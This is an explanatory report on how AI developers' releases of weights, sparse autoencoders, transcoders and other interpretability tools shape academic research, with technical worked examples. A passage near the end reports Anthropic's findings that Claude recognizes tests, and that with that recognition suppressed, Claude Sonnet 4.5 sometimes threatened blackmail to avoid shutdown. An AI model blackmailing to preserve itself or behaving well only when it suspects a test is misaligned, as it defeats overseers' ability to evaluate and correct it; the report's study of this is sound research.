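# How AI developers' release decisions shape academic interpretability research

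## What do academics need to look inside a language model, and who supplies it?

Interpretability research studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs, rather than how good those outputs are. Much of the work on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is "mechanistic", meaning that researchers look for the internal parts that produce a behaviour and then test their explanation by altering those parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires a mechanistic claim to be backed by an intervention, such as switching a component off and watching what changes, and does not accept a correlation as enough.

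Interpretability research requires access to a model's internals. Universities rarely train large language models themselves, so they depend on the models, and increasingly the analysis tools, that companies and a few non-profit groups publish.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, transforms the information at each token separately. The model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the vectors it computes while processing a text, so they change with every token.

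Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of this design that much later work adopts. Every token has a running vector, the residual stream. A layer takes its input from that vector and adds its result back to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream h after layer ℓ is

    h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

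The stream at any depth is the token's initial vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Layers pass information to each other only through the stream, so researchers often take measurements there. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

### Why a chat window is not enough

A chat interface takes text and returns text. Some programming interfaces also return probabilities for the next token, but they do not normally return the vectors the model computes along the way, called activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access and contrasts it with white-box access to weights, activations and gradients (which measure how a small change in one number would change the output).

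Studies of refusal, for example, have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request. To find such a direction, a researcher can run many harmful and harmless requests through the model, copy the activations at some layer and compare the two groups. To test it, the researcher adds or subtracts the direction partway through the computation, lets the remaining layers run and looks at the answer. Both steps need software that can stop the model at a chosen layer, which must run on a machine that holds the weights. Someone else can own that machine, as long as they allow the intervention.

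Having a local copy of a model's weights also lets researchers repeat an experiment years later. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a local copy stays the same, while a company can change the model behind its interface without notice.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An activation is hard to read directly, because single entries often respond to several concepts that seem unrelated. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a technical paper on Google's tools for its Gemma 3 models, write the two halves of an SAE as

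    encoder:   f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
    decoder:   x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

In this equation, x is the activation and x̂ is the reconstruction. The matrix W_enc has one row for each dictionary entry, or latent, and multiplying it by x gives every latent a score. The function σ then sets low scores to zero. Google uses a variant called JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own threshold and scores above it pass unchanged. The matrix W_dec holds one direction per latent, and the decoder sums the active latents' directions, weighted by their scores. Both b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets.

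This example uses an invented activation with three numbers, x = (3.4, 3.7, 2), and a dictionary of five latents. The offsets are zero and every threshold is 1. Each encoder row equals its latent's direction, which is how McDougall and colleagues set the rows before training.

| Latent | Direction | Score | Value after threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.0 | 5 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
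| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 2 |
| 4 | (−1, 0, 0) | −3.4 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −3.82 | 0 |

Two latents remain active. The decoder computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2), which is close to the original. The squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25.

Training adjusts all the weights and thresholds to minimize the sum of the squared error and a penalty λ for every active latent. In the example, this sum is 0.25 + 2λ. Keeping latent 2 at its score of 0.5 would make the reconstruction exact and the sum 3λ, so dropping it gives a lower sum whenever λ exceeds 0.25. A higher λ therefore leads to fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction.

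The dictionary width is the number of latents, which is 5 here. L0 is the average number of latents active at once. For this single activation, the count is 2. The main single-layer SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* have widths from about 16,000 to 1 million and target L0 values between 10 and 150.

A trained latent comes without a label, so McDougall and colleagues show a language model passages that do and don't activate the latent and ask for an explanation. They then check whether the model, given only that explanation and a shuffled list of passages, can pick out the ones that activate the latent. Many latents match a recognizable concept. Many papers call latents "features", but others reserve that word for the concepts a model uses. The distinction matters because an SAE gives one of several possible decompositions. McDougall and colleagues note that the field has no agreed measure of a good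 SAE.

### Transcoders, and two versions of each model

An SAE describes a vector at one point in the model. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure, but it takes the input of a feed-forward block and predicts that block's output. Because it imitates a step of the computation, researchers can use it to trace how latents in one layer feed latents in the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explored transcoders for this purpose.

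*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, is based on the cross-layer transcoder. Each of the transcoder's latents takes its input at one layer and contributes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and every later one, which shortens the chains a researcher has to trace. The transcoder approximates the model's feed-forward blocks. When the team replaced all of these blocks in an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. Training takes much more compute for deeper models, because a model with L layers needs L encoders but L(L+1)/2 decoders. Google's Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and so needs 903 decoders, and Barez and colleagues estimate the training time at about 3,844 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

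Most open models come in two versions. The base model has only had pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The instruction-tuned model, which is the one people chat with, is the base model trained further to follow instructions. The two produce different activations, so a tool built for one may not work on the other. McDougall and colleagues trained their SAEs on base models first, then adapted them to the instruction-tuned models using user prompts from public collections and the tuned Gemma models' answers.

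### Who supplies what

Weights come mainly from companies. A model has open weights if anyone can download them, whatever the license and whether or not the training data are public. In October 2026 the front page of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, listed 40 models. Google had made 18 of them, and Alibaba, the Chinese developer of Qwen, had made 12. The rest came from OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and two non-profit groups. Running a large model also requires expensive hardware. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight H100 processors even at reduced precision, which meant a cost of $200,000 for the processors alone. Small models need much less hardware, and some run on a personal computer.

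Training data and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training) let researchers study when a mechanism formed and which texts led to it. Companies usually withhold both. A fully open model includes them along with the training code. The best-known examples, EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, come from non-profits. Storage is a minor obstacle to sharing the data. Solaiman and colleagues consider the Pile, the 1,346-gigabyte text collection used to train Pythia, fairly easy to host.

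Interpretability artifacts, meaning trained tools for one particular model such as SAEs and transcoders, come from more varied sources. Companies produce the large suites because they are expensive to make. For *Gemma Scope*, Google's first such release, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used more than a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. They identified the high cost of training as the factor limiting SAE research outside industry. Artifacts also come from outside the company that developed the model. Neuronpedia's list includes SAEs for Llama from a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, and others for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and OLMo 3 from a single researcher, David Chanin. The start-up Goodfire offered SAEs for two of Meta's models in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

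Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private but publishes tools for other developers' models. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning an activation into a passage of plain English, hundreds of tokens long. As a check, a second network tries to rebuild the activation from the passage. Academics can use the versions Anthropic trained for several open models, but they cannot apply the method to Claude.

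Researchers who use hosted tools need little hardware of their own. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* says the site is free to use "with no setup and no GPU". Visitors can use a web browser to search latents, test them on new text or change a model's output with them. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started the site in 2023, and its funders include charitable foundations and Anthropic. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of the code and more than four terabytes of data, so that others could run their own copy if the site closed. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes a pair of systems for experiments that need more than a web page. A researcher writes an intervention in ordinary Python code and sends it to shared servers that hold the model. Public money pays for much of NDIF. Northeastern University (2024), which leads the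 project, announced a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation, and NDIF's *The Fabric* lists a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois as a partner. A service like this can give access to the internals of a model only if its operators can obtain the weights.

One study may draw on several of these suppliers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) examines Qwen 3, whose weights come from Alibaba, using transcoders from earlier work by Hanna and colleagues. Two lead authors at Yale and Columbia contributed much to the transcoder method. Academics therefore supply ideas and sometimes tools, but the research still depends on a company first deciding to publish weights.

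### What a developer decides at release

When a developer publishes a model with tools for studying it, each of its choices affects what outsiders can do without training something new.

| Decision | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Model | Which models outsiders can open at all, which of them come with artifacts, and whether those fit the base version, the instruction-tuned version or both |
| Size | The hardware a researcher needs, and whether the model is large enough to show the behaviour in question |
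| Layer | Whether a researcher can follow a computation from start to finish or only inspect it at a few depths |
| Position in the layer | Whether the tool describes the attention output, the feed-forward output or the residual stream |
| Dictionary width | How finely the tool divides concepts: a wide SAE often splits one broad latent into several narrow ones |
| Sparsity (L0) | The balance between a short description and an accurate one |
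| Random seed | Whether researchers can check that a latent reappears when the developer repeats the training with different random choices |
| License | Who may use, change and pass on the files; a model and its SAEs can carry different terms |
| Duration of support | How long the developer hosts the files, corrects errors and provides tools for newer models |

Many of these settings have no neutral value. Whoever trains an SAE must choose its width and sparsity, and training one for every combination would be too expensive even for Google.

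These decisions may shape what academics study, which could distort what the field learns about language models in general. Release notes, license texts and paper counts can show that researchers use what developers publish. It is harder to show that a release caused a line of research, because a team that works on Gemma may have chosen it for its SAEs, for its small size or out of habit. The worry about distortion has a concrete basis, because according to Barez and colleagues, most of the evidence comparing types of SAE comes from Llama and Gemma models, and nobody has established whether it holds for other model families.

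## What have developers released, and what have they held back?

Google has published two large sets of interpretability artifacts for its Gemma models, and Alibaba has published one for Qwen. OpenAI and Anthropic have also trained SAEs on their own leading models, but they kept the SAEs private while letting outsiders browse the results. Both companies have released code, and Anthropic has also released trained tools for other companies' models.

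### Gemma Scope (2024)

Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024. Lieberum and colleagues point out that earlier SAE research on modern models had mostly dealt with the residual stream at a single layer. Gemma Scope covered every layer of two base models, Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers).

Each of those layers has SAEs at three positions: the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream after the feed-forward block. At each position, Google trained SAEs of two widths, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the 2B model and about 16,000 and 131,000 for the 9B. That makes 26 × 3 × 2 = 156 combinations of layer, position and width for the 2B model and 42 × 3 × 2 = 252 for the 9B. Google published several SAEs with different L0 values for each combination, so the release contains more than 2,000 SAEs.

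Coverage outside this core is much thinner. Google trained residual-stream SAEs at every doubling of width from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents for one middle layer of each model (layer 12 in the 2B, layer 20 in the 9B), so that researchers could see how an SAE changes as it gets wider. SAEs with about 1 million latents exist for three layers of each model. Gemma 2 27B, the largest model in the series, has SAEs at only three of its 46 layers, all of the same width. Google also trained one set of transcoders, for the 2B model.

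The 9B is the only model with SAEs for its instruction-tuned version, again at three layers. Lieberum and colleagues had some evidence that SAEs trained on a base model also work on the tuned version. They had the tuned 9B model write answers, then replaced its activations with SAE reconstructions and measured how much worse its predictions became. SAEs trained on the base model worsened predictions almost as little as SAEs trained on the tuned model, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The team guessed that tuning adds some chat-specific concepts that matter little for predicting the next token. A researcher who studies chat behaviour may want those concepts, so the result only partly supports the decision not to release SAEs for the other tuned models.

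Much of the engineering effort went into storing activations. Activations from 8 billion tokens, at one position in one layer of the 9B model, fill about 100 tebibytes. Training a single SAE at full speed requires reading more than a gibibyte of them per second. Google stored the activations because rerunning the model to regenerate them would have cost at least ten times as much as keeping them for the weeks or months of the project. Few university groups could store activations at this scale.

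### Gemma Scope 2 (2025)

Google released the successor on 19 December 2025. In it, McDougall and colleagues supply tools for the base and instruction-tuned versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3 (270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B). Every layer has SAEs at the same three positions as before, and a transcoder for its feed-forward block. These all-layer tools come in two widths, about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, with target L0 values of 10 and 100.

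Researchers have more SAEs to choose from at four depths, roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model (layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the 27B model). At these depths, the SAEs also come in a width of about 64,000 latents, and the target L0 values are 10, 50 and 150. SAEs with 1 million latents exist only at these depths, and only for the residual stream.

The same restriction applies to random seeds. Google retrained its single-layer tools with other seeds at the four depths, for only one combination of width and L0 in each series. It did not retrain the all-layer tools this way. A researcher who wants to check whether a latent reappears with a different seed can therefore do so at only one setting in each series, unless they train more SAEs themselves.

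In the instructions that accompany Google's files for the tuned 4B model, McDougall and colleagues also recommend the four-depth SAEs to anyone who is not tracing a full circuit. They suggest a width of 64,000 or 256,000 and a medium L0, defined as 30 to 60.

The release also includes two tools that span several layers. A crosscoder is an SAE whose latents describe activations at more than one layer, and Google trained crosscoders on the residual stream at the four depths. The other tool, the cross-layer transcoder, exists only for the 270M and 1B models. McDougall and colleagues do not say outright why they stopped at 1B, but it was probably because the compute needed rises steeply with the number of layers. The team found that multi-layer tools took much more compute to train than single-layer ones, so it started each of them from finished single-layer tools to reduce the amount needed.

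Anyone who wants to trace a computation through the 4B, 12B or 27B model has to use the single-layer transcoders, whose results are harder to read than those of cross-layer transcoders. McDougall and colleagues compared the two types on one prompt to the tuned 1B model and found that the cross-layer version needed fewer latents to account for a given share of the model's answer.

McDougall and colleagues at Google reported that producing the suite involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters. The first Gemma Scope needed roughly a fifth as much storage. The team described the new suite as, to their knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

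Google does not appear to have made a suite for Gemma 4. In April 2026 Google's developer documentation directed users to Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 and to the older suite for Gemma 2. In July its Gemma Scope product page still presented the Gemma 3 tools. The SAEs in *Gemma 4 SAEs* (2026), on Neuronpedia, come from Decode Research, the organization behind Neuronpedia. They include a residual-stream SAE with about 65,000 latents at layer 21 of one of the smaller Gemma 4 models.

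### Qwen-Scope (2026)

Alibaba's Qwen team released its own suite of SAEs in spring 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes 14 groups of SAEs for seven models, three from the Qwen3 series and four from Qwen3.5. Each group has one SAE for every layer of a model, all with the same width and L0. Across the 14 groups, that makes 544 SAEs.

Five of the models are ordinary, or "dense", transformers with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters. The other two, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many feed-forward networks and each token passes through only a few of them. Neither of Google's two suites covers mixture-of-experts models.

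Qwen-Scope is narrower than Gemma Scope 2 in other ways. All its SAEs describe the residual stream, so researchers have to train something new to isolate what an attention or feed-forward block contributes. The release has no transcoders, so researchers can't use the standard method of tracing circuits unless someone else supplies transcoders. The team lists no repeated runs with different random seeds. Six of the seven models have SAEs for the base version only, and the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, has them for the instruction-tuned version only, so researchers can't compare a model's SAEs before and after tuning, as they can with the paired files in Gemma Scope 2.

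For the dense models, the width is 16 times the length of the residual-stream vector, which gives about 32,000, 64,000 or 80,000 latents. Each width is available with an L0 of 50 or 100. The mixture-of-experts models have two SAEs per layer, one with 32,000 latents and an L0 of 50 and the other with 128,000 latents and an L0 of 100. Because width and L0 change together, a researcher who finds a difference between these two SAEs can't tell which setting caused it.

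The files are available for download, but the version hosted on Neuronpedia offers less. When Neuronpedia added the suite in May 2026, it made browsable pages for one middle layer in each of three Qwen3.5 models. Visitors to the *Qwen Scope* page could look through examples for each latent but could not test the latent on their own text.

### GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet: results to browse

Anthropic and OpenAI published their best-known SAE results a few weeks before Google released Gemma Scope. On 21 May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) described three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. The SAEs have about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and all three were trained on residual stream activations from the middle layer of the instruction-tuned model. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly because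 training on it takes less compute, and the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

Readers of the online paper can click on a latent and see passages that activate it. One latent in the largest SAE responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. But readers can't run a new sentence through the SAE to see whether that latent responds, or add its direction to Claude's activations to see what the model would write. They also depend on Anthropic's own measurements of the SAEs' quality. Anthropic reports that about 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves around 12 million latents in use.

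OpenAI followed on 6 June with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which describes an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Its method, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. The team picked a layer five-sixths of the way through the model because they expected layers near the end to contain many concepts, as long as the layer was not so late that it dealt only with predicting the next token.

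According to *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI released its code for training SAEs, a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, and a website that displays latents from GPT-2 small and GPT-4. GPT-2 small is a far weaker model from 2019 whose weights anyone can download. For GPT-4, the website shows documents in which a latent is active, but OpenAI has not released the SAE or the model's weights.

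Outsiders can therefore repeat the method but not the main result. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. That figure measures how much of GPT-4 the SAE fails to capture, and nobody outside OpenAI can check it or test a better SAE against it. Gao and colleagues report that the findings they tested on both models were similar in kind, so GPT-2 small is a reasonable place to check some of them. They ran other tests on only one of the two. They also found that, among models built like GPT-4, larger ones needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. Outsiders cannot test that finding with SAEs for a single small model.

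OpenAI has since published the weights of a more recent model, gpt-oss. The gpt-oss SAEs that Neuronpedia lists come from Andy Arditi, an outside researcher. OpenAI's own entry on that list instead covers small transformers that it trained with most of their weights at zero to make their circuits easier to understand.

### The SAE releases compared

The table covers SAEs but not transcoders or other tools. "Extra seeds" means repeated training runs that differ only in their random choices.

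| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope | GPT-2 small SAEs | GPT-4 SAE | Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Google | Google | Alibaba | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Date | July 2024 | December 2025 | Spring 2026 | June 2024 | June 2024 | May 2024 |
| Models | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B, 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B | GPT-2 small | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
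| Layers | All in 2B and 9B; three in 27B | All | All | Layer 8 in the paper's experiments | One, five-sixths of the way through | One, in the middle |
| Positions | Attention output, feed-forward output, residual stream | The same three | Residual stream | Residual stream in the paper's experiments | Residual stream | Residual stream |
| Widths | 16k and 65k (2B) or 131k (9B) at all layers; up to 1M at a few | 16k and 262k at all layers; up to 1M at four depths | 32k to 128k | Several, including 131k | 16M | 1M, 4M, 34M |
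| L0 | Several values for each SAE | 10 and 100 at all layers; 10, 50 and 150 at four depths | 50 and 100 | Several, up to 512 | Fixed in advance by the method | Below 300 |
| Base or tuned | Base; a few for the tuned 9B | Both | Base, except Qwen3.5-27B | Base | Described only as GPT-4 | Tuned |
| Extra seeds | None listed | One width and L0 setting, at four depths | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed |
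| Access | Download | Download | Download | Download | Browse | Browse |
| Described by | Lieberum and colleagues | McDougall and colleagues | *Qwen-Scope* | Gao and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Templeton and colleagues |

The two releases that outsiders can only browse have by far the widest dictionaries and are for the most capable models of their time, but each covers only one layer. Among the SAEs in the table, only Google's and Alibaba's let researchers follow a concept through every layer of a model with at least a billion parameters.

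### Anthropic's tools for other companies' models

Since 2025 Anthropic has repeatedly demonstrated a method on Claude and then released a version for open models. The first case was the circuit-tracing method that Ameisen and colleagues had presented. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the latents that contributed to a particular output and the links between them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a code library on 29 May, with an interactive version on Neuronpedia. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built the library while in Anthropic's fellowship program. Researchers can use the library to generate graphs, change the value of a latent and see whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

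Anthropic's first examples came from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma graphs combine Anthropic's code with Google's model and the one set of transcoders that Google had trained for the first Gemma Scope. Google's decision to train transcoders for one small model therefore helped determine which models outsiders could first try Anthropic's method on.

The second case is the natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a passage of English. Anthropic announced it on 7 May 2026 along with several findings about Claude, including one on whether Claude recognizes that it is being tested. On a test of destructive behaviour during coding, the generated passages showed signs of this awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it in its answers. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% in real conversations from users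 who had agreed to share their data. Anthropic also warned that the passages can be wrong and sometimes include details that appear nowhere in the conversation.

Outsiders received the training code and finished versions for open models. *NLA Models*, kitft's collection on the file-sharing site Hugging Face, includes versions for Llama 3.3 70B (layer 53), Gemma 3 27B (layer 41), Gemma 3 12B (layer 32) and Qwen2.5 7B (layer 20), each of which works only at the layer listed. According to kitft's notes for the Qwen version, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, activations rebuilt from the English text capture about 75% of the variation in the originals, measured on text like that used in training.

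People without the hardware to run these models can use two of them, the Llama 70B and Gemma 27B versions, through Neuronpedia. The default limit is 120 requests an hour, each for up to 16 tokens, or 1,920 tokens an hour in total. That is enough to examine a few short conversations but would make a large experiment slow. The site offers higher limits on request. Researchers can also train a version for another layer or model, but this requires reinforcement learning (training by reward) on two copies of the language model.

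The third method, the Jacobian lens, takes far fewer resources to extend to new models. For every word in a model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say that word later. It doesn't use a learned dictionary, so researchers don't have to choose a dictionary width. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (6 July 2026) reported that these patterns reveal intermediate steps in Claude's reasoning. When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the computation, and Claude answered 8. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6.

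Anthropic released the code and a demonstration on open models. Neuronpedia soon offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest being a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. It also found "spiders" at the top of the list when it put the same question to a Qwen model, so at least the simplest example can be reproduced on another model.

Other findings remain specific to Claude. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and it never did. After Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside the model linked to words such as "fake" and "fictional", it sometimes threatened blackmail. This suggests the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognizing the test. Academics can't repeat the experiment on Claude, though they can look for the same effect in open models.

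### The reasons developers give

Lieberum and colleagues justified Gemma Scope mainly by arguing that the high cost of training SAEs holds back research outside industry. They added that Anthropic's and OpenAI's SAEs were for proprietary models, which made it harder for others to build on that work. They covered every layer because they considered this essential for tracing circuits. Their paper ends with a list of problems they hoped others would take up. Some are about particular models, such as how Gemma 2 2B adds numbers, and others are about the method, including whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts at all.

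Safety was a more prominent reason for releasing the second suite. McDougall and colleagues hoped that researchers would use it to examine AI agents and to find remedies for hallucinations, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). They included the 27B model because some behaviours appear only in larger models. Their example was C2S Scale, a model of that size that helped to discover a potential new cancer therapy pathway. Google had not trained any of the tools on C2S Scale, so the example is not evidence that the tools work for such cases. In the technical paper, McDougall and colleagues also said they were now less excited about research into new SAE designs than about circuits and practical uses.

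The Qwen team presents its suite as tools for developing models. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by how strongly they responded, found one associated with Chinese text and suppressed it, after which the model replied in English. Other applications in *Qwen-Scope* include finding redundant questions in benchmarks, detecting toxic text in several languages and training models not to repeat themselves endlessly. These uses would help companies that build products on Qwen, which may be part of the appeal for Alibaba, though the team does not say this. The team also wants to give outside researchers an open foundation for studying Qwen.

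Goodfire already had a commercial use for the Llama SAEs it released. They ran inside Ember, its service for inspecting and steering models.

Developers have said less about why they withhold things. Templeton and colleagues gave the clearest explanation, writing that Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". For the same reasons, they did not report the model's size and removed the units from some charts. They did not say which details were sensitive for safety and which for competition. OpenAI said it was sharing its methods to make it easier for others to train large SAEs, but gave no reason for withholding the GPT-4 SAE.

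Some of the likely reasons for withholding these tools follow from how they work. Publishing an SAE would reveal the width of the model's residual stream, because each direction in the SAE's dictionary has that many entries. An SAE is also of limited use to someone who cannot obtain the model's activations. The obstacle is greater for natural language autoencoders, because both halves are modified copies of the model under study, so publishing the version for Claude would mean publishing weights derived from Claude. These reasons are inferences, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not give them in their announcements.

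Developers often don't explain their more detailed choices either. The Qwen team does not say why it trained SAEs only on the residual stream, or why Qwen3.5-27B is the only model with SAEs for the tuned version. Google does not say why it repeated its training with new seeds at only one setting. Limits on computing power could explain why Qwen kept to the residual stream and Google to one setting, since each additional SAE requires more of it. They do not explain why Qwen chose the tuned 27B model over the base version, because training an SAE takes about the same computing power for either.

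## How do the chosen layers, dictionary widths and training data limit what can be found?

If a researcher searches a published SAE and finds no latent that responds to some concept, the model may not use that concept. But the dictionary may also be too narrow, the concept may be rare in the SAE's training text, or training with another random seed might have produced such a latent. Experiments that vary these settings show how strongly a developer's choices affect the result.

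### Dictionary width

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) present evidence from two experiments against some researchers' hope that a wide enough SAE would recover the complete list of basic concepts a model uses.

In the first, called SAE stitching, they moved latents from a wide SAE into a narrower one trained on the same activations. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the narrow SAE missed. If it gets worse, the narrow SAE already captured that information and now counts it twice. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, predicted the outcome fairly well. When they doubled the width of an SAE for GPT-2 small from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the wider SAE (43%) had no close match in the narrower one. One of these responds to the phrase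 "make sure". On text where it was active, error was 22% higher than elsewhere for the narrow SAE and 13% higher for the wide SAE.

The other latents in a wide SAE mostly represent the same information as those in a narrow one, but divide it differently. In feature splitting, narrower latents such as "algebra" and "geometry" replace a broad one such as "maths". Latents can also merge. A narrow SAE might represent a blue square with one latent for "blue" and another for "square", while a wide SAE uses a single "blue square" latent, which is sparser because only one latent is active instead of two.

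In the second experiment, Leask and colleagues looked for such merged latents by training a small SAE on the dictionary of a large one. The small SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These decompositions were approximate, capturing about 55% of the variation in the large SAE's directions.

Leask and colleagues concluded that no single SAE width is right and advised researchers to try several, though they studied only two models and no very wide SAEs. Some releases don't include enough widths to follow this advice. *Qwen-Scope* provides SAEs of only one width for each dense model, so a researcher who wants to compare widths must train another SAE.

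Extra width also improves accuracy modestly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which tests a new kind of cross-layer transcoder, reports that between about 8,000 and 33,000 latents, each doubling of the dictionary reduced the unexplained variation by about 11%. At that rate, a dictionary four times as wide still leaves about 80% of the original unexplained variation.

### Sparsity and feature absorption

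Splitting causes a more serious problem when one concept always occurs together with another, as the word "short" always occurs with the concept "starts with S". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem feature absorption. If the SAE had separate latents for the two concepts, both would be active on "short", at a sparsity penalty of 2λ. Training can lower the penalty to λ by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leaving the first-letter latent inactive on that word, with no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

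In one of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, trained on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". The latent for "short" points about a fifth as strongly in the "starts with S" direction as the general latent does, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching off the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. After researchers removed only the "starts with S" part from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

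A researcher who reads only the passages that activate the general latent would not notice the passages where it should activate but doesn't. These omissions matter most if someone wants to use a latent as a detector, for instance of deceptive behaviour, because the detector could miss cases for no apparent reason.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of Google's and some they trained for small Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The SAEs that best identified first letters had an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, although the best value varied by letter. In Gemma Scope 2, the SAEs that cover every layer have a target L0 of either 10 or 100. If width and sparsity have the same effect in Gemma 3, the most prone to absorption of these SAEs should be those with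 262,000 latents and an L0 of 10.

McDougall and colleagues used a training method called Matryoshka, which may help with feature splitting. It requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own, which encourages the SAE to keep its general latents. They list its effect on feature splitting as an open question.

The choice of L0 can also change a study's conclusion. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used 90 SAEs, trained for two Gemma models and one Qwen model, to test whether SAEs with easily explained latents are also better for steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a latent's direction. The rank correlation between the two qualities, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if they are opposite, was about 0.30 across all the SAEs. It was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 near 50, but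 there was no clear relationship at 520 and 820. Researchers who relied on Qwen-Scope's L0 values of 50 and 100 would have seen only the sparse end of this range.

### Random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They used a matching algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% between SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on Pythia 160M.

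Even across nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different random seeds, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, so a single published SAE probably leaves out some understandable concepts. The overlap between SAEs shrank with wider dictionaries and grew with longer training. An older type of SAE was more consistent across seeds than the TopK type, which the Qwen team used.

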